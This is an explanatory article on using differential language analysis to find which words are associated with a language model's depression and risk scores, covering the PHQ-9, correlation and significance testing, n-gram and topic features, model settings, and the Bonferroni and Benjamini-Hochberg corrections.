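# Differential language analysis for finding the words behind a language model's risk judgements

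## Language, risk scores and the question the method answers

Differential language analysis (DLA) is a statistical method for finding the words, phrases and topics that are associated with a measured quantity, called the outcome. Researchers test thousands of words from a large set of texts, one at a time, against the outcome and keep those whose link to it is too strong to be explained by chance. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues introduced the method at the University of Pennsylvania. Their 2013 paper, *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, used it to relate people's Facebook messages to their age, gender and personality. In some recent work, the outcome is a language model's judgement about the text.

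Suppose an online survey asks people whether they have been depressed over the last two weeks, and tells them to write at least a paragraph about whatever matters most to them. One person writes that they have felt low since the spring, sleep badly and no longer see the point of cooking. A language model gives the paragraph a depression score of 14 out of 27, and a psychologist asks which words produced that score. The person and the score are fictional, but the survey question is real. In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 several hundred essays written in answer to it, and used differential language analysis (DLA) to look for words associated with the model's scores.

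A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Starting from some instructions and an essay, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces the 14 in the same way as any other token. The model may do something internally that resembles adding up symptoms, but nobody programmed it to, and the output alone does not show whether it does.

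The task in this example is risk identification, which means judging whether a text shows a symptom or a danger and how severe it is. A score of 14 describes the writer's last two weeks and does not predict the next two. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 180 case descriptions based on people's past experience of suicidality or self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse. Both models named the right kind of risk every time, and they matched the person's own rating of its severity in 84% and 81% of cases, respectively. The researchers wrote the descriptions with one main risk in each, so the test was easier than a real conversation.

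A model's own explanation of what produced the score of 14 may well be correct, but it needs to be checked against something else. Ganesan and colleagues had GPT-4 quote the passages it took as evidence for each symptom. These quoted passages, called cited spans, are also generated text. A model that has learned from a great deal of writing about depression can produce a plausible list of evidence for almost any gloomy paragraph, whatever actually affected the score. If the score also depended on the essay's length or a passing mention of unemployment, nothing in the procedure would force the model to list that. Having the model write its evidence before its score probably helps, because it then predicts the score partly from the quoted passages, but the rest of the essay can still affect the score. One candidate for an independent check is the pattern across many essays and many scores.

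### The questionnaire behind the score

The 27-point scale comes from the PHQ-9, a short depression questionnaire that Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested on 6,000 patients in American clinics. Its nine items cover the nine symptoms in the standard psychiatric definition of major depression at the time: loss of interest, low mood, sleep problems, tiredness, changes in appetite, feelings of failure or guilt, trouble concentrating, moving unusually slowly or restlessly, and thoughts of death or self-harm. People rate how often each has bothered them over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) through 1 (several days) and 2 (more than half the days) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20, so the fictional writer's score is at the top of the moderate range.

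A study of this kind can have two such totals for the same person. The self-report score comes from the questionnaire the writer filled in. The model score is the number the language model returns after processing the essay, and it can differ from the self-report score.

Two people can also have the same total without sharing a symptom. One person can score 12 by sleeping badly, feeling tired, eating poorly and failing to concentrate nearly every day, and another by having low mood, loss of interest, guilt and thoughts of death just as often. A word may therefore correlate with the total because of only one or two of the nine items.

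A high total is also not a diagnosis. In a subsample of 580 patients, a mental health professional interviewed each person without knowing their questionnaire result. Of the patients with major depression, 88% had scored 10 or more. But of the 55 patients who scored 15 or more, only 28 had major depression, and 17 of the others had a milder depressive disorder. A model that matched the questionnaire perfectly would reproduce these errors.

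### Correlation, effect size and p-value

A correlation measures how closely two quantities fit a straight-line relation. It runs from −1, where one falls steadily as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where both rise steadily together. Suppose four people write essays in which the word "tired" makes up 0, 1, 2 and 3 per cent of the text, and their depression scores are 4, 8, 12 and 16. The correlation is exactly 1. If the fourth person scores 8 instead of 16, it drops to about 0.63.

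Real correlations between a questionnaire and anything else tend to be lower than that. When Kroenke and colleagues had patients answer the PHQ-9 again by telephone within 48 hours, the two sets of totals correlated at 0.84, which is about the questionnaire's correlation with itself. The correlation between the total and the number of recent doctor visits was 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so the total accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in visits. The link is real, but it would be little help in guessing how often a particular patient sees a doctor.

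An effect size measures how strong a relation is, and a correlation is one example. To compare two groups, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individuals typically lie from the average). If high scorers use "tired" 6 times per thousand words, low scorers use it 4 times, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate difference and 0.8 a large one. Differences in language are seldom that large. In *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, Park, Yaden and colleagues (2016) compared how much about 52,000 women and men on Facebook used each of 1,281 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to occur together. The average difference was 0.12, and the largest was 0.63, for a topic that began "excited, tomorrow, tonight".

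The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong if the word and the score were unrelated. In the example of the four essays, the four scores can be assigned to the four writers in 24 equally likely ways if the assignment is random. Two of these, perfect ascending order and perfect descending order, give a correlation of 1 or −1, so the p-value is 2/24, or about 0.08. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before they call a result significant, so even a perfect correlation is not significant here, because four people are too few to rule out luck.

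With enough people, even very weak relations become statistically significant. Schwartz and colleagues reran their analysis of gender on random subsets of their volunteers. With 50 people, no word or phrase had a significant correlation with gender. With 500 there were 7, with 5,000 there were 1,489, and with 50,000 there were 13,152, because larger samples made smaller differences detectable. A list of significant words is therefore hard to interpret without the effect sizes. A p-value is calculated by assuming that no relation exists, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. Reading a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the finding is false is therefore a mistake, though a very common one.

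### Closed and open vocabulary

Researchers have to decide what to count before they can apply any of these statistics. The older approach is a closed vocabulary, in which they draw up lists of words in advance. The best-known example in psychology is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program from the 1990s. Its current version has over 100 such lists, for categories such as anger or positive emotion, and calculates the percentage of a text's words that are on each list. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words, which scores 5.0% for positive emotion.

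Pooling words in this way helps because most words are rare. In *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis*, Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues found only 11 words expressing negative emotion among 500 words drawn at random from Facebook posts. Most short texts will not contain a particular word such as "miserable", but they will usually contain at least one word from a list of several hundred. Even so, LIWC's developers advise scepticism about texts shorter than 25 to 50 words, and a one-paragraph answer about mood may not be much longer than that.

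LIWC's weaknesses come from its fixed word lists. The program counts "mad" as anger even in "he's mad for her". More seriously, the name of a list can mislead. Park and colleagues describe people who had felt a sense of unity with everything and used more words from the "cognitive processes" list. The words responsible were mostly "all", "ever" and "every", which in that setting probably referred to a greater whole and had little to do with thinking. A fixed list also can't be used to discover anything its makers did not think of. An earlier study found that agreeable bloggers wrote "hug" more often, which LIWC would have missed because it had no category for physical affection.

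DLA uses an open vocabulary, which takes its features from the texts themselves. Every word or short phrase that enough people use becomes a candidate feature, and an algorithm groups words that occur together into topics. This approach can separate "sick of", which people high in neuroticism use disproportionately, from plain "sick", which might refer to influenza. It also captures more information. When Schwartz and colleagues predicted volunteers' gender, accuracy was 78.4% with the LIWC categories and 91.9% with words, phrases and topics taken from the messages.

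Results like these, together with the sudden supply of text from social media, drew many psychologists towards open vocabularies. Closed lists were still the most common approach in psychology as of 2020, according to Eichstaedt and colleagues, who recommend using both. *Beyond English*, an article on text analysis across languages and cultures, gives practical reasons for using closed lists: they require little technical skill, their results are fairly easy to interpret, and they do not need large datasets. Open vocabularies do need large datasets, as the counts for 50 and 500 people show.

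The case for an open vocabulary seems stronger when the scores come from a language model. Psychologists designed their word lists with human minds in mind. Nobody knows in advance which words affect a model's scores, and there is no particular reason to expect those words to fit the psychologists' categories.

### Going with a score and changing it

DLA considers each word separately and measures how strongly its use is associated with the outcome, usually controlling for variables such as age and gender. A word or phrase that passes this test of association is called a linguistic cue. The psychologist who asked what produced the score of 14 instead wanted to know which words, if changed, would have changed the score.

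When the method is used to study people, hardly anyone confuses words that correlate with a trait with words that cause it. Schwartz and colleagues found that volunteers who live at high elevations write "the mountains" more often and those at low elevations write "beach". Deleting "the mountains" from someone's messages would not change the elevation where they live. Similarly, the words in a diary may reflect depression, but editing the diary afterwards does not change the writer's depression. The researchers describe some of their personality findings as "only language correlations" that point to areas for further study.

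When a language model gives the score, the text really is a cause, because the essay is the model's only information about the writer. If the instructions and settings stay the same, any difference between two people's scores must come from a difference between their texts or from randomness in how the model picks tokens. Even so, a list of words correlated with the scores can include words that don't affect them and leave out words that do.

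If depressed people mention doctors more often, the word "doctor" will correlate with high model scores, even though the model may be responding entirely to the sleeplessness and hopelessness in the same essays. Changing "I told my doctor I can't sleep" to "I told my sister I can't sleep" might leave the score at 14. The word "not" appears in both cheerful essays ("I have not been depressed") and bleak ones ("I have not slept"), so its correlation with the score across a whole collection could be close to zero. But deleting it from "I have not been depressed" reverses the meaning of the sentence, and a competent model should return a very different score.

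A researcher can test whether a word affects the score by changing only that word and running the model again. Psychologists cannot do the equivalent with a person, but it takes little work with a model. Correlations are enough for a clinic that wants to describe the essays its model tends to score highly. But if the clinic wants to know whether a patient who writes "worn out" will get a lower score than one who writes "depressed" for the same condition, it has to change the words and compare the scores.

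## How the analysis is carried out, step by step

Anyone who plans to change words in an essay and run the model again first needs a shortlist of words worth changing, which DLA can supply. The usual method is the one Schwartz and colleagues applied to the Facebook messages of about 75,000 volunteers. They split the messages into words and phrases, turned each person's counts into frequencies, grouped words into topics, ran a separate regression for every word, phrase and topic, and drew the strongest results as a word cloud. A companion paper, *Toward Personality Insights from Language Exploration in Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013), explains some of their settings. *DLATK* (Schwartz, Giorgi and colleagues, 2017) describes the Differential Language Analysis ToolKit, free software that runs the whole procedure.

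### Words and phrases

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into units that can be counted. Most tokenizers broke ":-)" into separate punctuation marks, so the researchers built one that keeps emoticons whole. It does not correct spelling, and it treats other punctuation marks as separate units. For example, DLATK's *Advanced Feature Extraction*, a page of worked examples, lists the misspelling "charecter" followed by a comma as a two-word phrase.

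The program then lists every n-gram, or run of n consecutive words, with n from one to three. "I feel so tired" contains four single words, three pairs and two triples. Most pairs and triples in a large collection are accidents of grammar, so the researchers kept only those whose words occur together far more often than chance would produce. They measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

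PMI(phrase) = log [ p(phrase) / ( p(word 1) × p(word 2) × … ) ]

Here p is a word or phrase's share of the collection. Suppose a collection of a million words contains "worn" 100 times and "out" 3,000 times. If words fell in random order, "worn out" would turn up about 0.3 times. If it actually turns up 60 times, the ratio is 200, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of that, about 5.3. If "and tired" turns up 45 times when random order would give 15, its PMI is only about 1.1. Schwartz and colleagues kept a phrase if its PMI was more than twice its number of words, so a two-word phrase needed more than 4 and a three-word phrase more than 6. Under this rule, they would keep "worn out" but not "and tired".

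This filter causes a problem in work on depression because "not" is a very common word. If the same collection contains "not" 10,000 times and "depressed" 1,000 times, chance predicts "not depressed" 10 times. To reach a PMI of 4, the phrase would have to appear about 550 times, more than half of all uses of "depressed". The rule would therefore tend to discard "not depressed", the phrase that reverses the meaning. DLATK is a little more lenient with pairs. According to DLATK's *Filter multigram features based on how commonly they appear together*, the software divides the PMI by the number of words minus one and by default requires a result of 3, so a pair needs a PMI of 3 and a triple still needs 6.

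The next step is to remove rare features. Schwartz and colleagues dropped every word and phrase used by fewer than 1% of their volunteers, or about 750 people, which left 24,530 n-grams. Without such a rule, most of the tests would be on words that almost nobody writes. In the DLATK tutorial, which uses data from 500 bloggers, filtering reduces 65,593 distinct words to 1,872. DLATK's developers recommend in *DLA Rules of Thumb* having at least half as many features as authors, but no more than the number of authors. For 955 essays, that means roughly 480 to 955 features.

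Dropping rare phrases is a limitation for risk identification, because people can express a wish to die in many ways and each wording may occur in only a handful of essays. If five writers out of 955 use the phrase "end it all" and the model gives all five a very high score, a 1% cutoff removes the phrase before anyone tests it.

### From counts to frequencies

Someone who writes 10,000 words will use "tired" more often than someone who writes 1,000, whatever their mood. The next step therefore divides each count by the author's total to give a relative frequency:

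p(word | author) = number of times the author uses the word / all the words the author wrote

DLATK divides the count of each phrase by the author's total number of phrases of the same length. One author in its examples wrote 1,049 words in 13 messages. A phrase cannot run from one message into the next, so these words make 1,036 pairs and 1,023 triples.

Schwartz and colleagues then applied the Anscombe transformation, which replaces each count by 2√(count + 3/8). Regression tests are more trustworthy when the scatter is even, but word counts scatter more widely as their average rises. If uses of a word fall at random, individual counts typically lie about 1 away from an average of 1, and about 5 away from an average of 25. The transformation makes the scatter close to 1 for all but the rarest words. It also reduces the influence of the few people who use a word constantly.

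The 2013 article, however, applies the formula to the relative frequency p instead of the count, so the transformed value is 2√(p + 3/8). Relative frequencies are nearly always much smaller than 3/8, so the curve is almost a straight line over the range that matters. Its slope declines by only 1.3% between p = 0 and p = 0.01, where most words fall.

| Uses | Relative frequency p | 2√(p + 3/8), as in the 2013 recipe | 2√(count + 3/8), as designed | √p |
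|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 1.2263 | 2.35 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0076 | 1.2371 | 5.79 | 0.087 |
| 53 | 0.0505 | 1.3046 | 14.61 | 0.225 |

With the original formula for counts, each additional use of a word between 8 and 53 uses adds about 60% less to the transformed value than each additional use between 1 and 8. With the 2013 version, it adds only 3% less. The 2013 version therefore does very little to stabilise the variance, and the correlations should be almost the same without it. It does no harm, but people who use a word constantly keep nearly all their influence on the result.

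DLATK's documentation for *--anscombe* describes the same use of relative frequencies, but notes that the transformation is typically for variables with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts. DLATK's plain square root option does compress the high values, as the last column shows. Its logarithm option hardly does, since it turns 0.0505 into 0.0493. A researcher can also record only whether an author used the word at all.

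This last option is useful for short texts. Schwartz and colleagues required at least 1,000 words from each volunteer, and the average was 4,129. But in a 100-word essay, using "tired" once makes it 1% of the text and using it twice makes it 2%, so the relative frequency is a crude estimate of how often the person uses the word. For single messages, the DLATK developers usually prefer the yes-or-no version.

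### Topics

The analysis tests related words such as "exhausted" and "drained" separately, but topics group them together. Schwartz and colleagues found their topics with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a method that treats each message as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The program isn't given the topics in advance. It can start by assigning every word in every message to a random topic. It then repeatedly reassigns each word, and is more likely to choose topics that are already common in the same message and already contain the same word elsewhere. Words that tend to occur together gradually collect in the same topic. One resulting topic consisted of the days of the week, although the program had no information about what a weekday is.

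The researcher has to choose the number of topics. Schwartz and colleagues compared results for 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 topics and chose 2,000 as a suitable level of detail. They also adjusted a setting to favour fewer topics per message, because Facebook updates are shorter than the news and encyclopedia articles that people usually analyse with LDA. Both choices are judgements, and different ones would produce different topics to test.

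A person's use of a topic is a weighted sum over words:

p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

Suppose "tired" makes up 2% of someone's words and "sleep" makes up 1%. Suppose also that LDA assigns "tired" to a fatigue topic 50% of the time and "sleep" 80% of the time. If the person uses no other words from that topic, their score on it is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.018.

A few hundred short essays are too little text to produce thousands of reliable topics, so a researcher with that little text may prefer to use existing ones. The DLATK developers distribute the 2,000 Facebook topics, and their tutorial applies them to blogs. These topics reflect how words were used on Facebook, where "down" may have had more to do with evening plans than with mood. When researchers estimate their own topics, DLATK by default first removes the 50 most frequent words, which in English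 probably include "I" and "not". The developers advise looking through the topics before using them.

### One regression per feature

The central step measures how strongly each feature goes with the outcome. A regression finds the straight-line formula that predicts the outcome with the smallest total squared error. For one word, with age and gender as covariates, the formula is:

outcome = β × (use of the word) + γ₁ × age + γ₂ × gender + error

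The researchers first standardised each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so β is on the same scale for all words. Without covariates, β equals the ordinary correlation between use of the word and the outcome. When age and gender are included as covariates, it describes how the outcome differs between people who are alike in age and gender but use the word more or less often.

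Covariates can change a result a lot. Suppose a word correlates at 0.30 with the outcome and at 0.50 with age, and age correlates at 0.40 with the outcome. With age as the only covariate, the word's β is (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.50²), or about 0.13. More than half of the apparent link came from older people using the word more and also having higher scores.

Schwartz and colleagues ran this regression separately for each of the 24,530 n-grams and 2,000 topics. A single model containing all the words, which researchers normally use when they want accurate predictions, can hide some of the words associated with a trait. If "tired" and "exhausted" tend to appear in the same essays, that model can predict well while giving nearly all the weight to one of them and almost none to the other. Separate regressions avoid this problem, but they produce a list with many overlapping entries. For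 example, "exhausted" may be on the list only because the people who write it also write "tired".

A small example shows the arithmetic. Six people each write a 100-word essay. They use "tired" 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 times, and a language model gives their essays depression scores of 4, 6, 8, 12, 14 and 16. The average count is 7/6 and the average score is 10. For each essay, multiply the count's distance from its average by the score's distance from its average. The six products add up to 26. The squared distances add up to 6.83 for the counts and 112 for the scores, and the correlation is

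26 / √(6.83 × 112) ≈ 0.94

Each additional use of "tired" goes with a score about 3.8 points higher. Applying the 2013 version of the Anscombe transformation to the frequencies raises the correlation from 0.940 to 0.941. Recording only whether the writer used "tired" at all lowers it to 0.82.

The standard test gives a p-value of about 0.005, which would be convincing if "tired" had been the only word tested. But among 1,000 words unrelated to the score, about five would have a p-value at least this low by chance. Researchers therefore correct for the number of tests. Schwartz and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the required p-value by the number of features, while DLATK by default uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate. With the Bonferroni correction and the usual limit of 0.05, a word would need a p-value below 0.00005, and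 the p-value for "tired" is about 100 times too high.

No word could pass with six essays if the p-value came from shuffling the scores, as it did for the four essays earlier. Eight of the 720 possible orders produce a correlation at least as strong as the one for "tired", so its p-value would be 0.011. Even a word with six different counts in perfect order would have a p-value of 2/720, or 0.003. The standard test gives a smaller p-value because it assumes that the scores scatter around the line in a bell curve, and six essays are too few to check that. With 955 essays, a correlation of about 0.13 would pass.

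### Pruning and word clouds

Tens of thousands of regressions for each of several outcomes produce too many significant results to read in a table. Schwartz and colleagues displayed them as word clouds, in which larger words have stronger correlations and colour shows how often people use the word. These clouds are easy to misread because size shows frequency in an ordinary word cloud. In a cloud for depression scores, a large "hopeless" would mean that the word correlates strongly with high scores, even if few people use it.

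To make room in the picture, the researchers removed overlapping entries. They sorted the features by correlation and kept a phrase only if it contained a rarer, and so more informative, word than the matching entries above it. For example, if "day" has the strongest correlation, followed by "beautiful day" and "the day", they would keep "beautiful day", because "beautiful" is rarer than "day", and drop "the day". They left out a topic if at least four of its 15 main words were also among the 15 main words of a topic with a stronger correlation. The discarded features are still significant, so a word missing from the picture may still be a good linguistic cue, and someone choosing words to test on a model should work from the full table.

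### What the DLATK software adds

DLATK lets researchers analyse the same texts by message, person or county. They usually choose the level at which the outcome is measured, such as counties for death rates or people for questionnaire scores. By default, DLATK excludes people with fewer than 1,000 words and counties with fewer than 40,000, but accepts messages of a single word. Researchers who analyse 100-word essays by person have to lower the minimum, or DLATK will exclude every essay.

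When the outcome is a category, the software can run a logistic regression instead of a linear one, which models the probability of being in one of two groups, or compute the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the high group uses the word more than a randomly chosen member of the low group, with ties counting half. If a measure has no standard significance test, the program shuffles the data many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as strong. Researchers who work in R, a programming language for statistics, can use a similar package, *topics* (Ackermann, Gu and Kjell, 2024), which is designed to choose between linear and logistic regression automatically.

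A further addition is mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. DLATK's *--mediation* describes three regressions. One predicts the outcome from the starting variable and gives the total effect, c. Another predicts the mediator from the starting variable and gives a. The last predicts the outcome from both, and gives b for the mediator and c′ for what remains of the starting variable's effect. The indirect effect is a × b, which equals c − c′, and the Sobel test divides it by its standard error:

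z = ab / √(b²s_a² + a²s_b²)

where s_a and s_b are the standard errors of a and b. The documentation includes output for American counties, with high-school graduation as the start, a Twitter topic as the mediator and deaths from heart disease as the outcome. The indirect effect is 0.029, with a p-value of 0.008. But the total effect is −0.135 and the remaining effect is −0.164, so holding the topic fixed makes the link between education and heart disease stronger. The procedure also requires the remaining effect to be the smaller one, so this result fails as mediation despite its significant test.

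A mediation analysis could use the writer's self-report score as the predictor, the use of "tired" as the mediator and the model's score as the outcome. It would estimate how much of the agreement between the two scores is accounted for by the use of that word. This estimate would assume that the word affects the model's score, which is what the clinic wanted to find out.

### When the outcome is a model score

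The formulas stay the same when the outcome comes from a language model. However, the researcher now produces the outcome by running a program, and the program's settings become part of the measurement.

The first step is to specify the exact version of the model. "GPT-4" names a series of models, and Ganesan and colleagues used the one OpenAI labelled 1106. When they gave GPT-5 the same task, its scores for trouble concentrating correlated at 0.33 with the writers' own, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4. A list of words associated with one version's scores may not hold for the next, and a provider can retire a version before anyone has repeated the study.

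Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Ganesan and colleagues set it to 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token, so that others could reproduce the scores. Hosted models sometimes vary slightly even at 0, and scoring a sample of essays twice shows by how much. Temperature 0 also hides a model's uncertainty between scores. If a model assigns a probability of 40% to a score of 14 and 35% to a score of 10, it returns 14 every time. Averaging several runs at a higher temperature would reflect that uncertainty, but it would cost more.

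The prompt can influence which words correlate with the scores. Ganesan and colleagues told GPT-4 to score the clearly stated symptoms first, with quotations, and then to estimate the others based on the severity of those it had found. Under this rule, a sentence about sadness can also raise the scores for sleep and appetite. If "sad" correlates strongly with the total score, the prompt may be part of the reason.

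Changing the wording of the prompt would probably change the list of words. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the prompts tell the model to score interview transcripts on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on death and self-harm. One prompt tells the model to rate each symptom only from what the participant explicitly reports. Another tells it to use every cue, including tone, word choice and the subjects the participant avoids. If hesitant words were associated with high scores under the second prompt, the association would partly reflect the model following its instructions.

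Some replies will not fit the requested format. In Ganesan and colleagues' study, 59 of 956 replies had small faults, which the researchers corrected by hand. For example, GPT-4 renamed symptoms or added "Financial Worries", which is not in the questionnaire, and the researchers left such additions out. Correcting 6% of the replies is unlikely to affect the results much if the rules are fixed in advance. Dropping those replies could affect the results more, because essays that produce unusual replies may also be worded unusually.

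#### What counts as one observation

The significance tests assume that observations are independent. With one essay and one score per person, as in Ganesan and colleagues' data, each person is one observation. Ten scores of the same essay are not independent, so the researcher should average them before running the tests.

Chat logs make the issue more serious. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) covers 187,093 conversations from only 766 people, and 500 conversations about running could all come from one person. A correlation of 0.01 would have a p-value of about 0.00002 if every conversation were treated as independent, but 0.78 with 766 independent people. The study gives each participant equal weight in its main comparisons. When it analyses individual conversations, it uses standard errors that account for similarities between conversations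 from the same person.

#### Number or category

GPT-4 returned both a total from 0 to 27 and a category from "None" to "Severe". The total is usually the better outcome to use because a category discards information. Suppose the researcher in the six-essay example records only whether each score is 10 or more. The three high scorers used "tired" 1, 2 and 3 times and the three low scorers used it 0, 0 and 1 times, which gives an AUC of 0.94. But there are only 20 ways to split the six essays into high and low groups of three, and four of them separate the counts at least as sharply, so the p-value from shuffling rises from 0.011 to 0.2.

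A category is more suitable when the decision has two options, such as whether to refer a patient, or when the model uses only a few of the available scores. For sleep problems, GPT-4 gave 0.4% of the essays the maximum score of 3, although 30% of the writers had given themselves that score. For an item like that, comparing scores of 0 with all higher scores loses little information.

#### Which text to analyse

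Ganesan and colleagues divided each essay into the cited spans and the rest rather than analysing it as a whole, even though any part of it can affect the score. They took n-grams that at least ten people used, about 1% of the sample, and compared how frequent each was inside and outside the spans. They kept the n-grams that differed significantly and passed a PMI filter, and tested only those against the total score. This design shows whether cited language is associated with severity, but it misses words that are equally common inside and outside the spans, however strongly they are linked to the score, because they never reach the second test.

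Cited passages also don't always show what raised a score. In one example from the study, GPT-4 quoted "my emotions are unpredictable" as evidence about trouble concentrating, then scored that symptom 0. A count of cited words would include this quotation along with passages cited for symptoms scored 2.

A researcher can also run DLA on the model's replies, which contain its reasons for each symptom. This describes how the model writes when it gives a high score, but the analysis easily becomes circular. Because the prompt asked GPT-4 to print a severity category, the word "severe" in its replies would correlate strongly with the total, and a researcher would learn nothing about the essays from that correlation.

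#### Which covariates to hold fixed

Age and gender are sensible covariates in a study of people because they affect both language and personality. A writer's age can affect a model's score only through the words, however. If older writers mention retirement and the model scores them higher for it, controlling for age would hide part of a real effect. Essay length, by contrast, is a property of the text itself and could affect the score directly. Testing words with and without length as a covariate shows which results depend on it.

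The self-report score can also serve as a covariate. If "tired" still has a positive β when the regression includes that score, then among people who rated themselves as equally depressed, those who write "tired" more tend to get higher model scores. The resulting list of words is more useful than the plain correlations for finding words to which the model may give too much weight. It may still include words that the model weights appropriately, because the questionnaire measures depression imperfectly and "tired" may reflect some of what it missed.

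## False findings, missed findings and exaggerated effects

If a researcher tests 1,000 words against a model's depression scores and none of them is related to the scores, about 50 will still have a p-value below 0.05, because each word has a 5% chance of getting one. These false findings may even look sensible, since it is easy to think of a reason why "kitchen" goes with high depression scores after seeing that result.

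Usually some of the words are related to the scores. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 words are, and the test detects 60 of them. About 45 of the 900 unrelated words will also pass, so about 43% of the words on the resulting list are false findings, and the researcher has no sure way to tell which ones.

### Two corrections on the same list

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, illustrate the problem with a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The trial's researchers made 15 comparisons of patients' outcomes. Nine had p-values below 0.05, and the researchers reported lower mortality under one treatment based on a p-value of 0.0095, without correcting for the other 14 tests. The table lists the ten smallest p-values, and the other five range from 0.43 to 1.

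| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0033 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0033 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0033 | 0.0300 |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.0033 | 0.0333 |

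With 15 tests, the Bonferroni limit for each comparison is 0.05 / 15, or 0.0033. Three p-values are below this limit, but the one for mortality is not.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × rank / 15. The researcher starts at the bottom of the list and moves up until a p-value is within its limit, then keeps that result and everything above it. Here the search stops at the fourth p-value on the list, so the researcher keeps the finding on mortality.

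Under this procedure, whether one result passes can depend on the others. If the sixth and seventh p-values had been 0.022 and 0.023, the seventh would have been within its limit. All seven results would then have passed, even though the fifth and sixth were above their own limits. Similarly, a borderline word in DLA can become significant because the researcher tested it alongside many words with strong correlations.

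Bonferroni keeps the probability of even one false finding at or below 5%, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%. This means that with Benjamini-Hochberg, false findings would make up at most 5% of the list on average if researchers repeated the study many times. One list of 100 words could still contain no false findings, and another could contain 20.

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their procedure for screening, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but false leads would waste effort at the next stage. Choosing words to change in an essay is this kind of screening, because one useless word among 20 adds only a few runs of the model. Bonferroni is better for publicly claiming that a particular word goes with higher scores. Schwartz and colleagues used a stricter version, dividing 0.001 instead of 0.05 by the number of features. With 20,000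 features, a word needs a p-value below 0.00000005, and their sample of 75,000 volunteers was large enough to find associations at that threshold.

### What correlated words do to the guarantees

Words come in groups. People who write "semester" also tend to write "exam" and "professor", so the tests of these words are not independent.

Bonferroni's guarantee holds even when candidates overlap, but the correction becomes stricter than it needs to be. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* illustrates this for a closely related correction, using the extreme case of two identical candidates. Testing both adds no information but makes the significance threshold stricter for all the others. In DLA, "worn" and "worn out" are nearly identical candidates if hardly anyone uses "worn" without "out".

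The proof for Benjamini-Hochberg covers independent tests and a restrictive form of positive dependence. It does not cover two-sided tests with any correlation between them, as Fithian and Lei (2020) explain in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*. DLA's tests are two-sided, because a word can go with higher or lower scores. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is valid under any dependence. It divides the Benjamini-Hochberg limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 3.3 for 15 tests and 7.5 for 1,000. On the heart attack data, the procedure would accept the same three results as Bonferroni.

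For about twenty years, most statisticians believed that the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controlled the false discovery rate for correlated two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. At a nominal rate of 1%, the true rate there is above 1.04%. That excess would make no practical difference to a list of words.

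A larger problem is how much the share of false findings varies from one dataset to the next. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of which had no real effect, at a nominal false discovery rate of 10%. The average share of false findings was about 9%, whether or not the tests were correlated. Its standard deviation, however, rose from about 1 percentage point with independent tests to about 5 points with typical correlations of only 0.1 between tests.

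Strong correlations between features can produce many false findings at once. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, applied the procedure to thousands of biological datasets in which no feature had any real effect. It produced no findings in over 95% of the datasets with correlated features. In some of the others, as many as 20% of the features were significant, and in data on about 65 substances in urine, sometimes as many as 85% were. If one feature correlates with the outcome by chance, the features that go with it do too, and each one that passes loosens the limit for the rest. A long list of related words is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If students' essays got higher scores by chance in one sample, "semester", "exam", "professor" and dozens of similar words could all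 become significant together.

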